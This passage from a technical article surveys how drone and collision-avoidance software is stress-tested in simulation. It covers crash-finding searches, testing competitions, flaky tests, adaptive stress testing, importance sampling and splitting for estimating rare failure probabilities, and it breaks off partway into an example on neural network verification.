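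After several searches from different starting points, the testers may have a hundred critical tests, most of them near-copies. Comparing flight paths is a better way to spot the copies than comparing the ten numbers, because boxes in quite different places can produce the same flight. A common method, dynamic time warping, pairs up the points of two paths in order and adds up the distances between paired points, so a slow flight and a fast one along the same route count as similar. Testers can then group similar flights, keep one or two tests from each group, and ask an engineer to find the cause.

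### Starting from a flight that really happened

Invented layouts may not resemble anything the drone will meet. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presents SURREALIST, a tool that addresses this by copying a real flight into the simulator and then making the copy harder to fly.

For the copying step, the researchers flew a small drone across an empty parking area with a cargo container in the middle. SURREALIST received the flight log but not the container's size or position. It placed a box in the simulator and kept moving, resizing and turning it until the simulated path matched the real one. From one starting position, the largest gap between the two paths shrank from an average of 6.9 m to 1.1 m. The remaining difference on the time-warping scale was about 63. Repeated simulations of the same test differed by 58.5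 on average, so the match was about as good as the simulator's randomness allowed.

The final boxes differed from one search to the next, though. Several boxes can produce the same path, so a good match to the path doesn't prove that the box is the same as the real container. A wrongly shaped box may matter once the testers start to vary the scene.

For the second step, the drone flew a 50 m simulated route past a box the size of a small building. SURREALIST added another box of the same size and moved it around, looking for low values of this score:

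score = smallest combined distance to all obstacles + 2 × clearance

The first term draws the drone between the obstacles, and the second brings it close to one of them. Each test consisted of ten simulations because the results varied, and the search needed about 37 tests, or 370 simulated flights. All ten searches found a position where the drone sometimes crashed. In the final test of each search, an average of 25 percent of the simulations ended in a crash, and 84 percent were unsafe. As in the invented example, moving the boxes closer together made the drone safe again.

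This is good evidence that a small change to a passed test can lead to a crash, since in one search the second box moved only about 8 m. It is weaker evidence about real flights, because the mission in the second step was a simulation, not the copied flight from the parking area, and the study doesn't report flying any of the crashing layouts for real. The approach also seems to work on other machines. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) adapts SURREALIST and Aerialist to a four-legged robot.

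### What the competitions rewarded

Since 2024, researchers have compared search methods in an annual contest, the UAV Testing Competition. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first year's rules. Each tool received a mission and could add up to four boxes as obstacles. The boxes had to stand on the ground inside a marked area, be taller than 10 m and leave the drone a way through. A tool could run up to 200 simulations per mission. The organisers then flew up to 20 of its tests five times each. A run earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points if it came within 1 m and 1 point if it came within 1.5 m.

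test score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

A test that brings the drone within 0.25 m of a box on every run of a two-minute flight scores 6.25 if it uses two boxes and 1.56 if it uses four. The formula favours simple tests, which are easier to diagnose and to rebuild outdoors. The organisers also took points away for near-identical flights.

| Tool | How it searches | Total score over six missions |
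|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | Trains a generative network to produce failing tests | 53.69 |
| TUMB | Tree search | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | Alters earlier tests, taking cost into account | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Keeps varied tests spread over a map of test features | 21.31 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search guided by a cheap estimate | 18.47 |
| SURREALIST | Step-by-step search, as above | 9.67 |
| TAIiST | Language model | 5.81 |

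Scores varied widely between missions, which the totals don't show. TUMB scored 15.59 on one mission and 0.12 on another, although it submitted 69 tests for the second. DeepHyperion-UAV was fourth overall but won the hardest mission, and scored nothing on a mission that TUMB won. Because the results are so uneven, a drone builder would do better to run two or three different methods than to use only the overall winner.

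In 2025 the organisers halved the simulation limit to 100 and ranked the tools on failures and variety, with failures counting three times as much. Shrinah and Eder's tool won overall. It places boxes at random within the trap described above, checks each layout in a simplified simulator that ignores most of the physics and runs about ten times faster, and sends only the promising layouts to the full simulator. Its failure score was 17.26, according to the winners' slides, *Model based UAV test case generation* (DVClub, 2025). The evolutionary tool in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) scored 13.04, and a tool that learns by trial and error, in *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025), scored 1.95. Knowing how the planner makes decisions apparently helped more than using a sophisticated search.

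But a generator built around one trap will find many versions of that trap and little else. The 2026 competition rules reduced the weight of failures to half of the score and gave a quarter each to variety in the layouts and variety in the flight paths. The two hosts, the SBFT workshop and the ICST conference, ranked their entrants separately.

### What each kind of search costs and misses

The contest entries cover most of the methods a builder might consider.

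| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Many simulations of safe flights | Failures in a small corner of the permitted values |
| Evolutionary or step-by-step search | Tens to hundreds of simulations from each starting point | Failures far from the start, and those with no gradual warning |
| Tree search | More simulations for every obstacle added | Traps whose first obstacle looks harmless |
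| Learned surrogate | Thousands of simulations before the search begins | Dangerous tests that the surrogate wrongly rates as safe |
| Language model | Running the model and checking its output | Traps that depend on exact distances, and themes outside its usual repertoire |

Random sampling is easy to run on many computers at once and requires no assumptions about where the failures are. But if one layout in 10,000 is dangerous, 200 random flights have only a 2 percent chance of including one.

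Evolutionary search keeps a group of tests, discards the safest, and alters or combines the rest to make the next group. It works well when the clearance shrinks steadily as the tests get closer to causing a crash. But some failures appear abruptly. If the height filter fails only when dust reaches a certain density, every flight below that density looks equally safe, and the search has no basis for choosing which tests to keep.

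Tree search builds a test one piece at a time. In TUMB, each new level of the tree adds a box, and each new branch at the same level adjusts the latest box. The search runs more simulations on the branches where the drone has done badly. In the trap above, the first box does little harm by itself, so a tree search may turn to other branches before trying the second box that makes the trap dangerous.

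### Predicting clearance without flying

A surrogate is a fast model that estimates the result of a slow simulation. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the clearance from the ten numbers that describe two boxes. They ran 2,716 simulations of a single straight mission with random boxes, trained the network on 80 percent of the results and used the rest to check it.

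To test a new mission, they choose one of its straight segments, then rotate and shift the map until that segment lines up with the training mission. The search has two phases of 100 rounds each. The first generates random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. The second swaps in layouts that add variety, as long as their predicted clearance is below 1.5 m. They run only the final list of layouts in the full simulator.

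The researchers simulated 900 tests on three competition missions, and 375 (42 percent) were critical. Of the 2,716 constrained-random tests, 265 (about 10 percent) were critical. The constrained-random generator already aimed for a balanced mix of scenario types, so blind sampling would probably have done worse.

The two rates are hard to compare because the 10 percent comes from the straight training mission and the 42 percent from three others. The 42 percent also leaves out the 2,716 training flights. Including those, the researchers ran 3,616 simulations to find their 375 critical tests. If random tests had kept their 10 percent rate on the new missions, the same number of simulations would have found about 353. At these rates, the surrogate would find more critical tests than random testing only after about 830 search flights. After 10,000, it would have found about 4,200, while random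 testing would have found about 1,200 in the same total number of simulations, training included. A surrogate is therefore worth training for a team that will test many missions with the same software, but not for one that retrains its planner every week, because each new version would make the old training flights less reliable.

The network's predictions were also less accurate on missions unlike the training mission. The typical error was 0.50 m on the training mission, 0.71 m on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, 1.35 m on one that crosses it twice, and 1.46 m on one that crosses it three times. Shrinah and colleagues think the extra crossings caused the larger errors, since the network learned only from flights with one crossing. An error of 1.4 m is almost as large as the limit. With an error that size, the search could throw away a layout with a true clearance of 1.1 m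 because its predicted clearance was 2.5 m.

Nobody knows how often that happened, because the researchers simulated only the layouts that the surrogate selected. A builder could estimate the rate by simulating a few hundred of the rejected layouts, chosen at random. If 5 percent of those were critical, most of the critical layouts might be among the rejects, because the surrogate rejected far more layouts than it selected.

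Shrinah and colleagues also scored their tests under the rules of all three competitions. They came first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026, although they had the advantage of entering after the results were known. In 2026 their layouts were the most varied on every mission, but their flight paths ranked third or fourth of four for variety, because many different arrangements of boxes made the drone fly in much the same way. A tool called TLQD had by far the most varied flights, but only 21 of its 60 checked tests were critical, compared with 58 of 60 for the surrogate.

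In 73 of the 900 search flights, the drone didn't finish its mission within the 500-second time limit. The study counts these flights separately from the critical tests, but a delivery company would want to know why the drone got stuck.

### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can draw on general knowledge that a search over box positions lacks. TAIiST came last in 2024, partly because it submitted few tests. But on the three missions that Shrinah and colleagues rescored, 19 of its 24 tests were critical, a higher share than for any other 2024 entrant.

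In October 2026, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander published a more elaborate version in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. They tested it on a simulated ground robot, not a drone. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular arena without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote a layout, a second criticised it, and the first revised it. The robot then attempted the layout 50 times. If it did badly, the program prompted for similar layouts; otherwise, it prompted for something new. Everything ran on one laptop.

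Over 512 layouts, the robot succeeded less often than on layouts from either of two random generators. In one of the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 89 collisions in 50 attempts. The layouts may have been difficult partly because they allowed obstacles up to size 3, while the robot had trained with obstacles of size 1. Hodge and colleagues also found that small language models tend to repeat a few themes, so they included descriptions of recent layouts in the prompt and asked for something different.

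The results may carry over to a drone's planner because the task is similar, but the planner would also have to deal with wind, height and momentum. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes language-model agents that wrote 25 scenarios for drone missions such as delivering emergency supplies. Two evaluators judged all 25 relevant and useful, but their ratings measure plausibility and leave open whether the scenarios make drones crash. The agents included details that affect satellite reception, which testers without specialist knowledge often leave out. Language models may be more useful for suggesting what to vary than for choosing the exact numbers, which a conventional search can do with less computation.

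### Tests that fail on one run and pass on the next

The same test can end in a crash on one run and a safe landing on the next. Programmers call such tests flaky. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues simulated about 5,000 flights with PX4-Avoidance and attribute this flakiness to randomness in the sensors, the planner and the simulator (*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, 2025). According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the outcome can also change if a neural network takes slightly longer to run or a message arrives slightly late. If the drone is heading for the middle of a box, a delay of a few milliseconds may decide whether it turns left or right.

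The problem is common. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, were potentially flaky.

It would be a mistake to delete a drone's flaky tests (those that fail on some runs and pass on others), as ordinary software teams often do, because a layout that causes a crash on one flight in ten is a serious hazard. Khatiri and colleagues consider such borderline cases the most interesting. But testers need to know how often each test fails, and a search makes the rate harder to judge because it picks out tests that happened to fail. Suppose 200 tests each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the search flies each one once, about 20 will fail and go on the list. If the testers fly those 20 again, only about two will fail.

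Something like this may have happened in the 2025 competition. For one mission, a tool called PALM submitted 58 tests, and only one of the 20 checked was critical. The checking method could also partly explain this result, because Shrinah and colleagues average the clearance over three flights. For safety work, it is better to count the failures, because an average can hide a near miss. If a drone clears a wall by 3.0 m, 2.8 m and 0.2 m, the average is 2.0 m and the test counts as safe.

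Estimating how often a test fails takes more repeats than most researchers use. Suppose testers want to know whether a test fails 10 percent or 30 percent of the time. They fly it several times and choose 30 percent if the number of failures reaches a cutoff.

| Flights | Failures needed to choose 30 percent | Chance of mistaking 10 percent for 30 | Chance of mistaking 30 percent for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
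| 3 | 1 | 27% | 34% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 6% |

It takes about 40 flights to reduce the chance of each mistake to around one in 20. At five minutes per flight, each test takes more than three hours of computing, so it makes sense to remove the duplicates first and repeat only the tests that remain.

Repeating a test matters just as much after a repair. If a drone used to fail a test on a quarter of flights and the repair did nothing, it will still pass a single flight 75 percent of the time. The chance that it passes eleven flights in a row is about 4 percent.

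These calculations assume that one run doesn't affect the next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance from tests whose results vary because something changed between runs, such as a leftover file or a busier computer. In the second case, 40 repeats may share a hidden cause and provide little more information than one run. The paper's remedy is to start every run from exactly the same state.

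### From the simulator to the air

A crash in the simulator may come from a fault in the drone's software or in the simulator itself. The simulator may model sensors inaccurately. For example, a simulated camera may supply an exact distance for every point on a wall, whereas a real pair of cameras has to match details between two pictures and can fail on a blank surface. Wind is also a source of error, because air speeds up and swirls around buildings. Zhang and Agrawal (2024) found that common simulators didn't model wind realistically enough, so they built a tool for testing drones in realistic wind, described in *DroneWiS*.

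Timing errors are easier to quantify. Shrinah and Eder assume a top speed of 3 m per second for the PX4 drone in their simplified simulator. At that speed, with an extra delay of a tenth of a second, the drone would fly 0.3 m further before it reacted, a fifth of the 1.5 m limit.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal such delays. The simulator still simulates the drone's surroundings, but the software runs on the drone's real flight controller and onboard computer. Jiang and colleagues recommend this as the second of four stages, after testing in software alone. The third is real flight in an enclosed space with nets or tethers, often with a motion-capture system that records the drone's true position. The fourth is flight outdoors. They say many commercial developers skip the simulated stages and rely heavily on real flights, to save time or because they lack the equipment.

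A team could take the two-box trap through these stages by hanging fabric screens in a netted hall, starting with a wide gap and narrowing it between flights. Three flights without a crash would prove little if the trap causes a crash on only a quarter of attempts, as in the SURREALIST experiment.

There is some direct evidence that failures found in simulation also occur in real flight. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a search that used fuzzing, or feeding software random or unexpected inputs, to find faults in how a drone switches modes. During 18 months of development, thousands of hours of ordinary simulation and hundreds of real flights had revealed only one of these failures. The researchers then tried to reproduce six of them on a real six-rotor drone, where it was safe to do so, and four recurred. In one test, the pilot had to take over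 to save the aircraft. The two that did not recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the automatic response to faults. The researchers attribute this to differences between the simulation and the real drone.

Four out of six is encouraging, but with so few trials the true share could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. The faults were also in mode-switching logic, which depends little on wind or camera quality, so near misses with walls may well recur less reliably.

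*FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports closer agreement. A drone flew nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality, and the success rates did not differ significantly. The paper describes overall performance as statistically equivalent, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates were the same. Twenty flights of each manoeuvre are also too few to compare rare failures.

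A builder can measure the gap between simulation and reality for a particular drone by comparing the recorded paths of simulated and real flights, as *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes. If the real clearance is often half a metre smaller than the simulated one, the team can raise the minimum clearance it requires in the simulator from 1.5 m to 2 m. A crash that the simulator fails to show is harder to notice than one it wrongly shows, because testers may investigate a simulated crash but have no reason to look again at a simulated flight that went well.

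### Factors that nobody made a parameter

A search can only vary the conditions that testers let it change. In the first competition, every obstacle was a box more than 10 m tall, so no search could have found a crash into a cable over a garden. The organisers said they hoped to add trees, buildings, wind and lighting later. The competition's dataset now has columns for wind, but still none for dust, rain or an outdated map.

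Adding a column isn't enough if the simulator doesn't model the physics behind it. To reproduce the false altitude at Pendleton, the simulator might need to model how raindrops reflect a laser pulse, and the drone would need the new sensor settings. If a setting called "rain" only darkened the camera picture, it wouldn't affect the lidar, and the drone would pass every test. To reproduce the crane strikes at Tolleson, the simulator would need an obstacle that appears after the survey.

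Accident reports and specialists can suggest missing parameters, and failed attempts to reproduce a real flight in simulation may suggest others. If a drone drifted 2 m sideways over an open field and no arrangement of boxes reproduces the drift, something else pushed it or misled its sensors. The testers can then add wind or a false satellite position and see whether the simulated path begins to match the real one. This method works only for conditions that the drone has already flown through and recorded.

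## Estimating how likely a failure is

A search for crashes concentrates its runs in conditions where the drone does badly, so the share of runs that crash reflects how well the search finds crashes, not how often a customer would see one.

The crash rate in a search for failures can be far higher than the probability of a crash. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a self-driving truck that ran commercial planning software, and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. When they drew the errors at random from an assumed distribution, the truck never crashed in 2,000 runs. It crashed in 3.1 percent of runs when one search method chose the errors, and in 94.6 percent when another did. The software and the assumed distribution were the same each time.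 By the rule of three, the 2,000 clean runs put the crash probability below about 1 in 670. The two higher figures don't contradict that, because the search methods didn't draw errors at random from the assumed distribution.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses "failure rate" to mean the share of generated runs that end in a collision. This measures how efficiently the method uses computing, not the real probability of a collision. To estimate that probability from a list of crashes, testers need to know how likely each disturbance is.

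### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses that information to find the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that a search can almost always find some failure. For example, a strong enough simulated gust will push any drone into a wall, but an engineer learns little from that crash.

The method treats a simulated flight as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, a search program picks a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The simulator moves forward one step, the software under test reacts, and the program picks again. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current choice. The program learns by trial and error to maximise its total score:

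at each step: log(probability density of the chosen disturbance)

at the end, if the system failed: a fixed bonus

at the end, if it did not: minus the smallest miss distance

The miss distance guides the program toward a failure before it has found one, and the logarithms of the disturbances' probability densities then guide it toward likelier failures. If disturbances at different steps are independent, the density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities at each step, so adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of the sequence's density.

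Suppose gusts, measured in standard deviations, follow a standard normal distribution, and the drone hits a wall if its gusts over four seconds add up to 4. The log density of a gust x is −x²/2 plus a constant.

| Gusts in the four seconds | Score from the gusts | Density compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | −8 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | −4 | 55 times higher |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 403 times higher |

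All three sequences cause a crash, but the steady push is the most likely to occur. An engineer writing tests by hand might well start with the single violent gust.

When software hides its internal state, the program can still choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so a tree search can replay them to return to a promising moment, then continue with different seeds.

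### What it found in collision-avoidance systems

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test ACAS X, a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small unmanned aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the core of ACAS X is a large table with a penalty for every manoeuvre in every situation. Engineers computed the table by working backward from the moment of collision.

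To test a prototype of ACAS Xa, Lee and colleagues took the starting positions of 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic. The disturbances were the pilots' turns, climbs and speed changes when not following an advisory. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always followed a first advisory after five seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

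The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison, plain random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search. The other 82 encounters may have had no reachable near collision, or the search may have missed one.

Most of the failures had more than one cause, and several depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other when it began climbing. Other near collisions involved fast turns combined with fast descents, pilots who briefly manoeuvred against the advisory, or a sudden vertical manoeuvre just before two aircraft passed.

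With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and all three got the same instruction, so they closed in without gaining vertical separation. This flaw comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, which can work for each pair separately but fail when the pairs are combined. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

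Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 the other way round. A drone builder could use the same method to look for situations that a drone handles worse after an update.

Tests of ACAS sXu, the small-drone version, use a stricter definition of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype and counted a failure when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with a neural network that learns which disturbance to choose in each state, which worked significantly better. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed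 Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe a test of ACAS sXu on simple simulated multirotors that comply with advisories after one second. The trained network produced a failure in 97 percent of runs. This figure shows that the search is very effective, but it is not an estimate of the chance that ACAS sXu fails.

The probability densities are just as easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing encounter a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and suggest using such figures as a rough measure of likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino object that these values are meaningless as probabilities and can make a system look exceptionally safe. They are right about the absolute values, because a density depends on the units. If a simulator records one gust per second, switching from metres per second to decimetres per second makes each gust's density ten times smaller and the density of a 36-second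 flight 10³⁶ times smaller, even though the weather is the same. A density also describes one exact sequence of gusts and leaves out similar sequences that would cause the same crash.

### Newer searches find more varied failures

Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same failure repeatedly. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues compared it with a method that trains a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. This method starts with random error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30 percent, trains the model to produce similar ones, and repeats.

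The diffusion model's crashes were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and, under the assumed error distribution, far more probable. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find probable failures, but its settings may be partly responsible for this result. With a smaller penalty for runs without a crash, it found more probable crashes but found them less often. It cost about 2 cents of computing per crash, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion model.

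Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided nine crashes that the diffusion model produced. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and the other five were failures of the planner. A drone team could make the same check before spending weeks on a crash that no software could have prevented.

### Sampling the dangerous cases and correcting for it

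Importance sampling turns a biased search into an honest estimate. The testers deliberately draw dangerous disturbances too often, then give each failure a weight that cancels the bias:

weight = real probability density ÷ density used for sampling

estimated failure probability = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of all runs

Suppose a single gust follows a standard normal distribution, and the drone fails if the gust exceeds 4. The true probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000. With plain simulation, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(number of failures), so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, or about 3.2 million runs.

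Now the testers draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0. About half the runs fail, and the weight of a gust x works out as e^(8 − 4x). Four runs might go like this:

| Gust | Does the drone fail? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | No | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 0.000151 |
| 4.6 | Yes | 0.000030 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.000002 |

The contributions average 4.6 in 100,000, which is already the right order of magnitude for the failure probability. About 450 runs bring the relative error down to 10 percent, a 7,000-fold reduction in the number of runs needed.

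The method depends on sampling where failures occur. *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the formal condition that the sampling distribution must cover every disturbance that causes a failure. Suppose the drone also fails when a gust from the other side goes below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 in 100,000. A normal distribution centred on 4 covers those gusts in theory, but it produces one about once in 1.6 million billion runs. After 450 runs, the testers would still report 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with an error of 10 percent.

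Adaptive stress testing can help choose where to sample. Lipkis and Agogino did this for a simulated aircraft that gusts could push off the centreline of a runway, with failures on both sides. They trained a network to find failures, sampled around its choices, and drew from the ordinary gust distribution 5 percent of the time as a precaution. After 10 million runs, they estimated the failure probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The true value was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is impressive for such a rare event, but the uncertainty is large, and they warn that incomplete training consistently leads to estimates that are too low, which would make a safety case understate the risk.

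Importance sampling is harder on long flights because there are more disturbances to choose. *RADIUM* (2024), which presents a method for finding and repairing robot failures, describes this problem. Suppose the testers also shift 20 other gusts by half a standard deviation each, and those gusts have no effect on the crash. The extra shifts make the weights so uneven that reaching the same 10 percent error takes about 82,000 runs instead of 450.

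### Reaching a rare crash in stages

Splitting avoids having to guess where the failures are. It breaks one rare event into several fairly common ones. A drone that hits a wall must first come within 6 m of it, then within 3 m, then within 1 m, so:

chance of a crash = chance of coming within 6 m × chance of then coming within 3 m × chance of then coming within 1 m × chance of then hitting the wall

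Subset simulation is a widely used version. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024), which applies related methods to extreme weather, traces it to a 2001 paper by Au and Beck and says structural engineers have used it most. For a drone, it could work as follows.

1. The testers simulate 1,000 flights with gusts drawn from the realistic distribution. They keep the 100 flights with the smallest clearance, all of which came within 6 m of the wall.
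2. They copy these flights and slightly alter the gusts. They accept an alteration only if the flight still comes within 6 m, and they reject some of the alterations that make the gusts less probable, so that the group keeps the right mix of common and rare gusts. They continue until they have 1,000 flights again.
3. They keep the 100 closest flights, which now came within 3 m, and repeat the copying. The next round takes them to 1 m.
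4. In the final group of 1,000, suppose 200 flights hit the wall.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. It took about 3,700 simulated flights, in which plain simulation would produce fewer than one crash on average. The testers can also fix the share of flights to keep and use the results to set each distance, rather than choosing the distances in advance. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) takes this approach for power grids.

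In another version, when a flight gets within 6 m, the testers save the state of the simulation and restart several flights from that point, each with new random gusts. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) uses this method for collisions between vehicles. The method suits long flights, but it requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state.

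Splitting is a poor choice for the single gust above 4. If it keeps a tenth of the runs at each stage, it would need at least 17,500 runs for a 10 percent error, compared with 450 for importance sampling. Adding the 20 irrelevant gusts raises the number of runs for importance sampling to 82,000, but the minimum for splitting stays at 17,500 because those gusts don't change which flights come closest to the wall. In practice, splitting would need more runs than this minimum because the copies resemble each other.

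Splitting is therefore the better choice when a crash builds up from many small disturbances and nobody knows which ones matter. Importance sampling is better when there are few disturbances and testers know which ones are dangerous. Like evolutionary search, splitting needs signs of danger that build gradually before the crash, so it would not help with a false altitude reading that suddenly switches off the motors in mid-air.

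### An estimate for a simulated drone

In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), the same two NASA researchers, Lipkis and Agogino, use adaptive stress testing to find a probable failure, then estimate its probability by moving gradually between ordinary flights and failing ones. The method is rather like splitting, but without fixed stages.

The test case for the method is a drone that has lost control of its altitude. For five seconds, random disturbances move it up or down by about a metre each second, and it fails if it ends up more than 15 m too low. This problem is simple enough to calculate the failure probability exactly, and it is 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The method's estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹² after 10.1 million runs. The standard error was 0.575 on a natural-log scale, so one standard error either side of the estimate gives a range from 4.8 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5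 × 10⁻¹¹. Plain simulation would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure on average.

Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates tended to be slightly too high. Lipkis and Agogino have not yet explained this bias mathematically, but overestimating the likelihood of failure is safer than underestimating it, as their earlier method tended to do.

A second test involved a hovering multirotor whose hand-written controller had a misplaced sign. The error left diagonal strips in which the controller did nothing to bring the drone back. An experiment equivalent in size to ten million plain simulations produced no failures, whereas adaptive stress testing found the fault in about 10,000 runs. The paper gives no failure probability for this drone.

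Both are toy problems, a sensible choice because a method for estimating tiny probabilities needs to be checked against a known answer. But they are much simpler than a drone using cameras and a planner to fly through a garden full of cables. At five minutes per simulated flight, ten million runs would take one computer 95 years.

### The assumption inside every estimate

Every method described here starts with an assumed distribution of gusts, cranes or sensor faults. If that distribution is wrong, the estimated failure probability can be wrong too, and more runs won't correct it because they reduce only the error that comes from chance.

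*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) describes a rare failure in a way that makes this easy to see:

failure probability = chance of the rare condition × chance of failure in that condition

Suppose a builder assumes that a crane missing from the survey stands in the drone's path on 1 in 100,000 flights, and careful simulation shows that the drone hits it half the time. That makes 5 crashes per million flights, or about two a year at a base with 365,000 flights a year. If such cranes are ten times as common as assumed, the base will have about 18 crashes a year. The builder might still report a range of 4.5 to 5.5 crashes per million flights, because simulating more encounters with the crane doesn't show how common such cranes are.

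A wrong assumption doesn't always carry through in proportion.

| Error in the assumption | Effect on the estimated crash rate |
|---|---|
| A condition behind all crashes is ten times as common as assumed | 10 times too low |
| A condition behind a tenth of the estimated crashes is ten times as common | 1.9 times too low |
| A crash needs two independent sensor faults, and both are ten times as common | 100 times too low |
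| Gusts are 17 percent stronger than assumed, in the example where the drone fails above 4 | 10 times too low |

The last row is the most worrying, because a 17 percent error in wind strength is easy to make. Testers have few measurements of the strongest gusts between houses, so they usually fit a curve to ordinary gusts and extend it. The estimate then depends mostly on the part of the curve with the least data.

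Treating successive errors as independent can make the estimate even worse. If 50 satellite position errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that they all fall on the same side is about 1 in 560 trillion. But beside a tall building, reflected signals can push them all the same way. In a simulation with independent errors, such a flight would seem practically impossible, even though the drone might make one every morning.

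Aviation researchers have worked on this problem for decades. According to Katz and colleagues, the encounter models behind ACAS X use nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new kinds of aircraft there may be too little data, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

Even with good data, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. Lee and colleagues reproduce government results for one version of ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters. The probability of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 on one set and 187 in 10,000 on another, a 107-fold difference for the same software. The sets presumably differ in difficulty, so each figure can be correct for its own set without being the system's general failure rate.

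ACAS Xa did better than TCAS on all three sets, by 17 to 54 percent. A doubtful assumption seems to affect comparisons between two versions of software less than it affects absolute rates, but it could still reverse the result if it leaves out a weakness specific to the new version.

Warner and colleagues try to avoid measuring real sensor errors by setting a limit on them. They assume the position error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2 percent of the distance to the other car, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is practical because engineers can check a sensor against a specification. But a limit on the size of errors doesn't rule out errors that persist in one direction, and those may do more harm than larger errors that cancel out.

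A builder can publish separately how often the drone meets a hazard and how often it fails when it does. An operator who knows that the drone hits half the unmapped cranes it meets can combine that with a local count of cranes. With importance sampling, testers can also reweight their results for a different gust distribution without repeating the simulations, if the original runs covered the gusts that now matter. A table of crash rates under several plausible distributions would be more useful than one precise figure.

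### What a mathematical proof can add

For some small neural networks, testers can replace sampling with proof. The best-known examples are networks that researchers trained to approximate ACAS X's tables, because the tables take up a lot of memory. Katz and colleagues describe these networks as one of the first applications of neural network verification, which checks mathematically whether a property holds for every input in a given range. One such property is that the network always recommends an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below.

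A made-up network with a single internal unit shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose it takes two numbers, a between 0 and 10 and b between 0 and 3, and calculates how much better climbing is than descending:

u = the larger of 0 and (0.5a − 0.2b)

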